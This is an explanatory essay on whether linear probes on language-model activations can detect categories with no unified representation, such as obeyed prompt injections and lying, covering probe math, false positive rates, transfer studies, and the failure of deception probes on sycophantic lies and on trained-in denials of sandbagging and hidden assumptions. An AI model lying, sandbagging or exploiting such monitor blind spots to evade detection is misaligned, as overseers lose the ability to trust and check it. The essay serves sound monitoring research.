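# Can linear probes detect behaviors that have no unified internal representation?

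## Linear probes and what it means for a behavior to lack a unified representation

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers began using such classifiers around 2015 to find out what networks had learned about grammar and word meaning, according to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Companies that run language models now also want to use them for safety, to detect when a model is lying, helping with a cyberattack or obeying a stranger's instructions. Probes require little extra computation because the model already produces the numbers they use. Google DeepMind has used probes on its Gemini models for this reason, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

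"Lying" and "obeying a stranger" are categories that people defined. A model may have one internal signal for such a category, or several unrelated signals for different members of it. It is hard to say whether a linear probe can still detect the category when the signals are unrelated, partly because "detect" can mean several things.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's numbers separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). Attention and the neural network each add their results to the numbers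 already there.

An activation is the list of numbers that a model holds at one layer for one token. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and its activations have 4,096 entries each, so an email of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activations. Since attention carries information forward, the activation at the last token can hold information about everything before it. We can picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space, and a linear probe measures how far a point lies along a direction.

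### Training a probe

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes training probes to detect ambition. The researchers had a language model write pairs of sentences on a common template, one ambitious and one not. For example, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" is paired with a sentence in which the speaker only needs the followers to see something. Without this pairing, the ambitious sentences might also be longer, and the probe could learn length instead of ambition. The researchers ran each of the 11,854 examples through the model and took either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the data and kept 20% for the final test.

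The probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. All activations with the same score lie on a flat plane, so a cutoff on the score divides the space in two.

There are two common ways to choose w, and neither changes the model. Logistic regression converts each score into a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until those numbers match the labels as closely as possible. The difference of class means is a cruder method that sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples.

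A linear probe scores each token, but a whole email needs a single score. Probes usually get one by pooling, which often means averaging the scores of all the tokens. Averaging can hide one bad sentence in a long document, so some designs take the highest token score instead. The operator then picks a threshold, and the probe flags whatever scores above it.

Suppose a probe scores three emails that contain a planted instruction at 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and four harmless emails at 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 and −1.1. Pairing each bad email with each harmless one gives twelve pairs, and the bad email scores higher in all of them except 0.3 against 0.9. The AUROC is the share of pairs that the probe ranks correctly, here 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC near zero means the probe ranks almost every pair backwards, so reversing the sign of its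 score would make it nearly perfect.

The false positive rate depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, the probe catches all three bad emails but also flags two of the four harmless ones, a false positive rate of 50%. At a threshold of 1, it flags none of the harmless emails but misses one bad one. A probe with a high AUROC can therefore still raise too many false alarms to be useful. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless emails a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

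### Categories that people drew and the model may not have

Suppose an assistant reads its owner's email and obeys a line in one message that was meant for the assistant, not the owner. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. The instruction might be to send a payment to a new account, leak last month's correspondence, or do something as trivial as reply in capital letters. The owner would like a single detector for all three, since in each case the assistant has followed a stranger's instructions. But the model may represent the payment mainly as finance, the leak as the handling of private data, and the capitals as style.

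This makes obeyed injections a plausible case of a heterogeneous category, in which one label covers subtypes (here payments, leaks and format changes) that the model may represent in different ways. A unified representation would be one internal variable that takes the same value for all the subtypes and a different value for everything else. Herrmann and Levinstein set a similar requirement, which they call uniformity, for something to count as a belief in a language model. Their standard is fairly strict. If a model represented truth along a single line but switched which end meant "true" depending on the subject matter, they would count that as two codes. They also treat uniformity as a matter of degree, which seems right for injections too.

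The variable might be missing because nothing in training requires the model to classify things as a security team does. Training pushes a model to predict text and to give answers that people rate highly. The researcher also has to choose the property before training the probe, which Belinkov regards as an inherent limitation of the method.

The choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes that had to tell white stones from black ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabeled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did keep track of the board, but the first labels didn't match how it represented the stones.

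*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) examines how Gemma-2-2B picks up a concept from a short list of examples. For the list tomato, rose, cherry, cardinal and heart, the strongest feature separated tools from food. The transformation under study seemed to have no direction for redness, only a very noisy approximation assembled from other features. A redness direction might still exist elsewhere in the model.

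Behavioral results are weaker evidence of the same kind. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports compliance with 21 kinds of instruction. On an instruction to format text as lists with dashes, Llama 3 models scored 0.97–0.99, Qwen3 scored 0.34 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.07, while compliance with some other instructions was close to perfect across models. This pattern could arise if each kind of instruction had its own mechanism or if a single "comply" signal fed into many skills of uneven quality, and behavior alone cannot distinguish the two.

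### Fit, transfer and a shared variable

People who say that a probe "detects" a category may be making any of three claims:

- Fit: a flat boundary separates the labeled positive examples from the labeled negative ones.
- Transfer: the same boundary works on subtypes that were absent from the training data.
- Shared variable: the model has one internal variable for the category, and uses it.

A toy model with three numbers per activation shows how a linear probe can detect a behavior that has no unified representation. Suppose an obeyed payment request produces the activation (1, 0, 0), an obeyed leak request (0, 1, 0), an obeyed format change (0, 0, 1), and harmless email (0, 0, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1, 1) and bias b = −0.5 separates the obeyed requests from harmless email perfectly, scoring each obeyed request +0.5 and each harmless email −0.5.

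If the format changes are left out of the training data, the third entry is zero in every remaining example. Giving it weight would not improve the fit, so the probe ends up with weights (1, 1, 0). Format changes then score −0.5, the same as harmless email, and the probe misses all of them. The earlier probe's perfect fit also doesn't imply a shared variable. That probe adds the three entries, but if the rest of the model only uses them separately, the sum exists only in the probe.

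*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a good linear fit alone is weak evidence that a network is organized around a property. In a simulated network with random, untrained weights, a linear readout recovered two hidden quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, matching its performance on a trained network. Those quantities explained about 20% of the variance in the random network's activity, compared with about 99% in a wide network trained with a penalty on large weights. The experiments used simulations and vision models, so they don't measure anything about lies or injections.

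A probe can fit its training distribution perfectly and still fail to transfer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and report its opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so it is impossible to tell from ally data alone which of them a probe has learned. In one setting, two probes both scored 100% on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

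Such a failure can occur even when the information is still present, because the training set was too narrow to pick out the right direction. Jayabahu also trained a model by reward until it lied to the rival every time. Probes fitted on ally trials alone averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, but probes fitted on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations. The second set of probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the variety of the data may not fully explain the improvement.

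Probe accuracy alone does not show that a model uses a shared variable, because a model can hold information that it never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count.

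So researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, and the researcher watches whether behavior changes. Erasure removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

If erasing a direction makes the behavior worse, the model was probably using something along that direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn of several pitfalls in steering and erasure tests. A steering vector may affect more than one feature at once, and behavior may survive erasure because the model stores the same information elsewhere.

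The toy model shows both problems. Adding (1, 1, 1) to the activation for a harmless email turns on all three kinds of obedience, as if they shared one variable. Erasing (1, 1, 1) from the activation for a payment request leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). The probe no longer detects the request, but a component that reads only the first entry still receives two thirds of the payment signal. A better test would remove a direction learned from payments alone. If this also stopped leaks and format changes, the case for a shared variable would be much stronger.

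Work on lying shows that one of these three claims can hold without the others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance on lies told to please a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked well, but steering the model along the general direction slightly worsened its answers.

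How much the shared variable matters depends on the purpose. An operator who wants to detect the behavior needs a probe that works on new attacks, but doesn't need to understand the mechanism. Barez and colleagues accept probes for early detection for this reason, but reject them as proof of what a model uses. Someone who hopes to remove the behavior by deleting one direction does need the variable to exist.

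### What each kind of evidence can show

Geometry can show whether a flat boundary could cover several unrelated subtypes, but not whether a particular model's representations are arranged to allow one. Transfer tests measure how well a probe does on a subtype or dataset left out of its training. Tests on injections should also compare runs in which the model followed a planted instruction with runs in which the instruction was present but the model continued its task. Otherwise, a probe meant to detect obedience may only detect the presence of an attack.

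Control experiments test whether a probe relies on shortcuts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three modes of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but task format explained all of it. Interventions provide evidence about what the model uses, subject to the problems already described. Comparisons of probe designs can show that one flat boundary is too simple for a category, although a more flexible probe also has more capacity to memorize its training data. Tests across several kinds of misconduct show whether a single probe trained on all of them can match probes trained on each kind. Deployed monitors provide the false positive rate on real traffic, which matters most to an operator but is the weakest evidence about whether the model has a variable for the category.

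## What geometry permits: one boundary over several unrelated subtypes

The toy probe with weights (1, 1, 1) detected three unrelated subtypes because each shifted the activation away from those of harmless email, and the probe summed these shifts. Whether this works on real activations depends on where the positive and negative examples lie and how widely they scatter.

### When a flat boundary exists

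The convex hull of the positive examples is the set of all their weighted averages. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A flat boundary can perfectly separate the positives from the negatives if and only if their convex hulls share no points.

A linear boundary can separate the positive examples from the negative ones exactly when their convex hulls do not overlap. The linear score of an average is the average of the scores, so if every positive example scores above zero and every negative example scores below it, the same holds throughout their respective hulls, and no point can be in both. Conversely, if the hulls are apart, there is a closest pair of points, one in each hull, and the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining them separates the two groups. This is also the boundary with the widest margin, as *Compositional Generalization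 Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) recounts.

Suppose two numbers describe each email, x for payments and y for leaks. Obeyed payment requests lie at (4, 0), obeyed leak requests at (0, 4) and harmless emails at (0, 0). The convex hull of the obeyed requests is the segment from (4, 0) to (0, 4), and the line x + y = 2 separates it from the harmless emails. If a harmless email lay at (2, 2), no line could separate the two classes, because that point is the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4).

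Such collisions are rare among random points in high-dimensional space. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) argues that if n + 2 points come from a sufficiently regular distribution in n dimensions, the chance that one lies inside the hull of the others shrinks roughly as 1/n!. With thousands of dimensions and a modest dataset, a perfect boundary over unrelated subtypes should therefore usually exist.

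### How noise weakens a pooled probe

Emails within a subtype, such as two payment requests, differ in wording and length, so each subtype is a cloud of points. Suppose harmless email is normally distributed around the origin, independently in each direction, with standard deviation σ. Each of the k subtypes has the same spread, but subtype i is centered at distance m from the origin along its own direction eᵢ. The k directions are all at right angles to each other.

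A pooled probe that treats the subtypes equally adds up their directions and divides by √k to keep the weights at length 1:

w = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / √k

Harmless email then scores 0 on average, and an obeyed request of any subtype scores m/√k on average. Both scores have standard deviation σ, so the separation in standard deviations is

d = m / (σ√k)

The probe picks up noise from all k directions and signal from only one. Other weights could increase the signal from some subtypes, but only by reducing it from others. The squares of the k weights sum to at most 1, so at least one subtype must have a weight of 1/√k or less.

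The AUROC follows from d. Subtract the score of a random harmless email from that of a random obeyed request, and the difference is normal with mean dσ and standard deviation √2·σ. The chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33σ, and the probe catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of the obeyed requests.

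An operator could instead run k specialist probes, one along each direction, and flag an email if the highest of their scores exceeds a threshold tσ. A harmless email now has k chances to trigger a false alarm. It stays below the threshold on all of them with probability Φ(t)ᵏ, so an overall rate of 1% requires Φ(t)ᵏ = 0.99. An obeyed request escapes only if its own specialist and the k − 1 others all miss it, so the share caught is

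1 − Φ(t − m/σ) · Φ(t)ᵏ⁻¹

With m = 4σ, the two designs compare as follows at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Subtypes (k) | Pooled separation d | Pooled AUROC | Pooled probe catches | Specialists' threshold | Specialists catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% | 2.33σ | 95% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% | 2.81σ | 88% |
| 16 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% | 3.23σ | 78% |

This probe misses almost two thirds of the obeyed requests despite an AUROC of 0.92. With 16 subtypes, the pooled probe is so weak that adding up three of them and ignoring the other 13 would catch slightly more overall, about 10%.

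The specialists lose less because their threshold grows roughly as √(2 ln k) when k is large, whereas the shift the pooled probe needs grows as √k. Statisticians study this as the problem of detecting a signal in a few of many coordinates. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (2010) shows that a test based on the largest coordinate can detect such a signal once its strength is on the order of √(2 log p), where p is the number of coordinates. If each obeyed request moved all k directions at once, summing them would work better. But the specialists need examples sorted by subtype, which an operator may not have.

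These figures assume that the probes know the directions exactly and that the subtypes share nothing at all. A little overlap helps the pooled probe a lot. If every pair of directions has a cosine of ρ instead of 0, the separation becomes

d = (m/σ) · √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

With 16 subtypes, increasing the cosine between each pair of subtype directions from 0 to ρ = 0.2 raises d from 1 to 2, and the pooled probe detects 37% of cases instead of 9%. Two directions with a cosine of 0.2 are still 78° apart.

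Larger shifts would also make the dilution harmless. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) estimated the separation between the two classes along the best direction in each of its datasets, and found more than 20 standard deviations every time. A subtype with a shift of 20σ would keep a separation of 5σ even in a pool of 16. But the estimates used the same half of the data as the probes' training, which tends to inflate them, so separations on fresh data are probably smaller. Real pooled probes may resemble a sum of separate probes, since *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that joint training on several truth datasets worked about as well as adding the weights of separately trained probes.

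### Arrangements that defeat a flat boundary

A model can mislead a user by claiming more certainty than it has or by feigning ignorance. Suppose one direction tracked the gap between stated and actual certainty, with honest answers at 0, overclaiming at +4σ and feigned ignorance at −4σ. The honest answers would then lie between the two misleading subtypes, inside their convex hull. A linear probe could not use this direction to separate both subtypes from honest answers, because any weight on it that raises one subtype's score lowers the other's by the same amount.

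A probe along this direction would have an AUROC of 0.998 on one subtype and 0.002 on the other, or exactly 0.5 on an even mixture. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would catch 95% of the first subtype and almost none of the second, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful. Training might not find this direction, since the difference of class means is zero when the two subtypes are equally common.

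A quadratic score solves the problem. Let x be the position along the direction and use

s = x²

Both misleading subtypes now score around 16σ², and honest answers score around σ². Flagging every answer beyond 2.58σ on either side gives a false positive rate of 1% and catches about 92% of each subtype. Two specialist probes pointing in opposite directions would produce the same boundary.

Exclusive-or is harder to anticipate. A model lies when it denies something it takes to be true or affirms something it takes to be false. Write each answer as two numbers, the first equal to 1 if the model takes the claim to be true and the second equal to 1 if the model affirms it. Lies are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and honest answers are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The point (½, ½) lies in the convex hulls of both groups, so no line separates them, and a line can classify at most three of the four cases correctly.

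Adding a third number equal to the product of the first two would make a linear probe possible again. The weights (1, 1, −2) give every lie a score of 1 and every honest answer a score of 0. Whether a probe can work therefore depends on whether the model has already computed something like this product. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that linear probes could read exclusive-or combinations from Llama-2-13B even when the combination had no obvious use.

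The replies to the post are more varied. One reader ran a similar test on another model and got above 90% accuracy for each of the two features, but no more than 75% for their exclusive-or, which a linear probe can reach by classifying three of the four cases correctly. Another reader suggested that the combinations arise from interference. If the model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, a probe in thousands of dimensions can detect the difference, even though the model does not use it.

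A flat boundary can also fail because a single harmless case lies between two harmful ones. An owner who asks the assistant to pay an invoice and forward the receipt might produce an activation at (2, 2), halfway between the obeyed payment requests at (4, 0) and the obeyed leak requests at (0, 4). A pooled probe with equal weights gives all three the same score. Two specialist probes, each with a threshold of 3, would flag both attacks and leave the owner's request alone. So would a quadratic score of (x − y)², which is 16 for each attack and 0 for the harmless cases. A flat boundary would still fail if the owner's request were further out, at (3, 3), because the segment from there to ordinary email at (0, 0) passes through (2, 2), the midpoint between the attacks.

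### Subtypes that were missing from training

A probe may have to score a subtype that it never saw in training. Let u be the probe's direction, with length 1, and suppose the new subtype shifts activations by m along a direction at angle θ to u. Only the part of the shift that lies along u affects the score, and the noise along u is still σ:

d = (m/σ) · cos θ

At 60° the probe keeps half the separation. With m = 4σ, that gives an AUROC of 0.92, and the probe catches 37% of the new subtype at a 1% false positive rate. At 75° it catches about 10% at the same false positive rate. At 90° it flags the new subtype as often as harmless email, and beyond 90° it scores the new subtype lower than harmless email on average.

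Training on more subtypes can reduce the angle between the probe's direction and a new subtype's. Suppose the new subtype's direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each of k training directions, which are at right angles to each other. Its cosine with their sum is then 0.2√k. A probe trained on one subtype keeps 20% of the separation and catches about 6% of the new cases, while a probe trained on 16 keeps 80% and catches about 81%. The second probe catches only 9% of the cases in each subtype it was trained on. It does much better on the new subtype because that subtype shifts activations a little along all 16 training directions, and the probe adds up those shifts.

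Two dissimilar probes may be detecting the same thing, because the formula uses the angle between a probe and the shift, which can differ greatly from the angle between two probes. If a shift lies halfway between two probes that are at right angles, each probe keeps cos 45°, or 71%, of the separation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a related result, that the direction along which a model writes a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction used to read it out, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1.

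Real noise is also larger in some directions than in others. In their earlier study of truthfulness, Ying and colleagues found that the variation in the activations they studied effectively filled fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first with a standard deviation of 1 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5) are 79° apart, but their scores are almost identical because the second coordinate hardly changes.

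A cosine weighted by the variation in the data corrects for this:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here v is the best linear probe for the new subtype, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary within each class. Ying and colleagues show that this quantity equals the share of the best possible separation that u keeps, so it replaces cos θ when the noise is uneven. They also tested a variant in which Σ includes the difference between the classes. On eight general language tasks, the variant accounted for 94% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 6% for the ordinary cosine. However, computing it requires labeled examples of the new subtype, which an operator could use to measure the AUROC directly.

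### Why a perfect fit in many dimensions proves little

How impressive is it that one flat boundary covers a whole category? Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave a way to answer this by counting how many labelings a flat boundary can fit, and published the result in a journal in 1965. Take p points with no special alignments among them and a probe with N adjustable numbers, counting the constant b. Of the 2ᵖ ways to label the points positive or negative, the number that the probe can fit perfectly is

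L(p, N) = 2 · [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If some boundary that fits the existing labels passes exactly through the new point, a tiny nudge puts the point on either side, so the old labeling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so L(p, N − 1) of the old labelings extend in two ways, and

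L(p + 1, N) = L(p, N) + L(p, N − 1)

For four points at the corners of a square, N is 3 and the formula gives 14 linearly separable labelings out of 16. The other two are exclusive-or and its reverse.

In higher dimensions, these failures appear only when the dataset is large. A probe on Llama-3-8B has 4,097 adjustable numbers, so it can perfectly fit any labeling of up to 4,097 examples in general position, even a random one. It can fit half of all labelings of 8,194 examples, and practically none of those of 9,000. According to 37steps, a website on pattern recognition, Cover's result led to a rule of thumb that a classifier should have at least twice as many examples as features. The post on exclusive-or used far fewer, about 2,400 training statements for 5,120 dimensions. Only its accuracy on held-out statements is therefore informative, and the post's author conceded in the replies that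 those statements were not fully independent of the training set.

Cover also asked when a perfect fit to the existing examples determines the label of a new point. With random labels and fewer than about two examples per adjustable number, it almost never does, because some boundaries that fit every example put the new point on the positive side and others put it on the negative side. Even with four examples per adjustable number, about a third of new points are still undetermined, according to his formula.

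Curved boundaries can fit random labels even more easily. Cover treated a quadratic boundary as a flat one in a larger space, with an extra dimension for each product of two entries. For activations with 4,096 entries, this boundary has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, enough to fit half of all random labelings of almost 17 million examples. The quadratic score that separated opposed subtypes can therefore memorize nearly any dataset a researcher is likely to collect, unless the fit is constrained.

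The same counting applies to groups of subtypes. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) shows that, given K classes, a flat boundary can almost always separate a random selection of them from the rest once the number of dimensions is somewhat above K/2. If each class were a single point, a space of 4,096 dimensions would have a boundary for almost any grouping of several thousand classes, however arbitrary, and "obeyed injections" would be one such grouping.

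Real labels are not random, though, and Cover noted that he had left out the tendency of examples in the same category to cluster. If activations vary mostly in 100 dimensions, a probe also has less freedom to fit arbitrary labels than the total number of dimensions suggests. It would need very large weights to use the remaining dimensions, and most training methods penalize those. So the theorem is a reason to distrust a perfect fit on the training data, but we can't use it to work out how much of a particular probe's accuracy comes from memorization.

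Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure this directly. They trained probes to label each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

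A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network had a much greater capacity to memorize. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10, which reduces the number of independent directions it can use, raised its selectivity to 33.0 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

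However, control accuracy does not depend only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself to give the part of speech. The method reached 74.5% on the control task. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain the answers to a random task. That assumption looks doubtful, since activations that identify a word also identify any tag permanently attached to it.

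Another control shuffles the labels between examples, so that even word identity no longer predicts them. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that tracked whether a count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate with real labels and within 0.2 percentage points of 50% with shuffled ones, so the probes were not learning the label from an example's position in the sequence.

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. For a heterogeneous category, that conclusion needs a stricter control, since the model may encode every subtype and still have no variable for the category. Hewitt and Liang's idea can be applied to subtypes instead of words. A researcher with eight harmful and eight harmless subtypes could split the 16 at random into two groups of eight, train a probe on that split, and repeat this for many of the 12,870 possible selections.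 If probes trained on the random splits classify new examples about as well as the probe trained on the real one, the real probe's accuracy shows that the model can tell the subtypes apart, but gives no reason to think that it represents the harmful ones as a group.

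## Transfer tests between kinds of lying

### The dispute over a truth direction

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models have a direction for truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that large models do. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements built from fixed templates, such as that a city is in a particular country, and trained probes on the activation at the closing punctuation mark. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

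Earlier that year, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann had retested two existing kinds of probe on statements containing the word "not". The probes failed, even when the training data included negated statements, according to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024).

Negation is a hard case because "Paris is not in France" is false, even though Paris and France are closely associated. A probe trained on affirmative statements might learn that association instead of truth, and would then get negated statements backwards. Marks and Tegmark found a related reversal in the largest LLaMA-2 model, where the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability as text was 0.85 for the city statements and −0.63 for their negations. Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated statements about Spanish words.

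The answer also depended on the layer. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the axis separating true from false statements about cities pointed the opposite way from the axis for their negations. The two axes were at right angles some layers later and eventually aligned.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They described two directions, one for truth in general and one whose meaning flips when a statement contains a negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes them from four averages:

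t_A = mean(true affirmative) − mean(false affirmative)

t_N = mean(true negated) − mean(false negated)

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N

t_P ∝ t_A − t_N

The general direction is t_G, and t_P is the direction whose sign flips under negation. Suppose true and false affirmative statements differ on average by t_A = (1, 1), and true and false negated statements by t_N = (1, −1). Then t_G lies along the first coordinate and t_P along the second. A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses the weights (1, 1), which give true and false negated statements the same average score, because 1 − 1 = 0. It performs at chance on negations, although a probe that used only the first coordinate would work on both kinds. If the second coordinate were twice as large, the affirmative probe would score false negated statements higher than true ones. A failed transfer test therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction.

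Later work supports this picture but complicates it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the flipping direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, against about 10% for the general direction, but that the general direction accounted for more than the flipping one by the middle layers. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found three directions in Llama-2 at right angles to each other. One separates statements by whether they are true, another by whether they would be true without the "not", and the third by whether they contain a "not". Each property is the exclusive-or of the other two, so here the model has already computed the combination that a linear probe needs.

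Researchers also disagreed about how much transfer is enough. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe, and counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer. Because 0.5 is chance level, a probe could pass this test and still be far too inaccurate to use.

For simple facts, there is also causal evidence of a shared variable. Marks and Tegmark took directions learned from city statements and added them to the model's activations while it judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, computed from city statements and their negations, scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for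 turning true into false. Logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, though the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as classifiers.

### From instructed lies to strategic ones

A model that states a falsehood may be mistaken, so a probe for lying must detect when the model says something it takes to be false. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on instructed honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on scenarios such as insider trading, where the model has a reason to deceive but no direct order to.

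*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-implemented the method. Each training example pairs a system prompt that encourages honesty or deception with a factual statement cut off five words before its end. The probe learns from the last five tokens of the shortened statement. The cut often removes the words that would make the statement true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction. At test time, the paper averages the probe's scores over the model's reply and sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

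Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the result only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each reply. With the error corrected, the share of lies caught on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold catches fewer lies because it is higher, so the original would have raised more false alarms than intended. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks replies.

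Even a correct threshold of this kind is little evidence of how a probe scores honest replies in tempting situations. Ordinary requests seldom involve fraud or secrets, and a truthful answer to a question about insider trading might score higher than a recipe.

Cooney and colleagues also tested whether the method transfers to lies learned in training. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behavior and deny it when asked. One version deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, and another assumed that the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. They kept only denials where the model's written reasoning gave clear signs that it knew the denial was false. For the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these denials. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies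 flagged and the share of honest replies not flagged, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The probe still ranked many of the lies above honest replies, but the threshold no longer separated them.

The training may not be the main cause of the drop. When the researchers prompted an unmodified model to keep the user's gender secret, the same probe's AUROC was 0.68. The drop occurred even though their version of the method could choose a small neural network, which allows a more flexible boundary than a linear classifier.

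### Ten datasets and one pooled probe

Ying and colleagues tested transfer across ten datasets on Llama-3.3-70B. Five contain true and false statements of different types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Three come from earlier research and cover insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance. The researchers built the other two to test unusual kinds of lying.

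For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science or mathematics question on its own. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert who favored a particular answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest comparison, the biography and question were the same, but the expert favored the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

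For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user expected falsehoods, so the researchers labeled true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any one of the ten datasets had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples from the same dataset. Those trained on one of the five truth types also transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. But the AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance.

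The result on inverted expectations is hard to interpret. The truth probes had an AUROC of 0.55, but it would have been near 0 if they had tracked literal truth and near 1 if they had tracked honesty as the researchers defined it. It is also debatable whether a true statement is a lie just because someone asked for a false one. The failure on sycophancy is easier to interpret, though the researchers chose the layer and the type of probe for good transfer among the truth types, which may have somewhat exaggerated the contrast.

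#### Why plain angles mislead

Ying and colleagues compared the probes' directions using the covariance-weighted cosine from the previous section, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity. They used the variant in which Σ includes the difference between honest and deceptive examples. Across pairs of datasets, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

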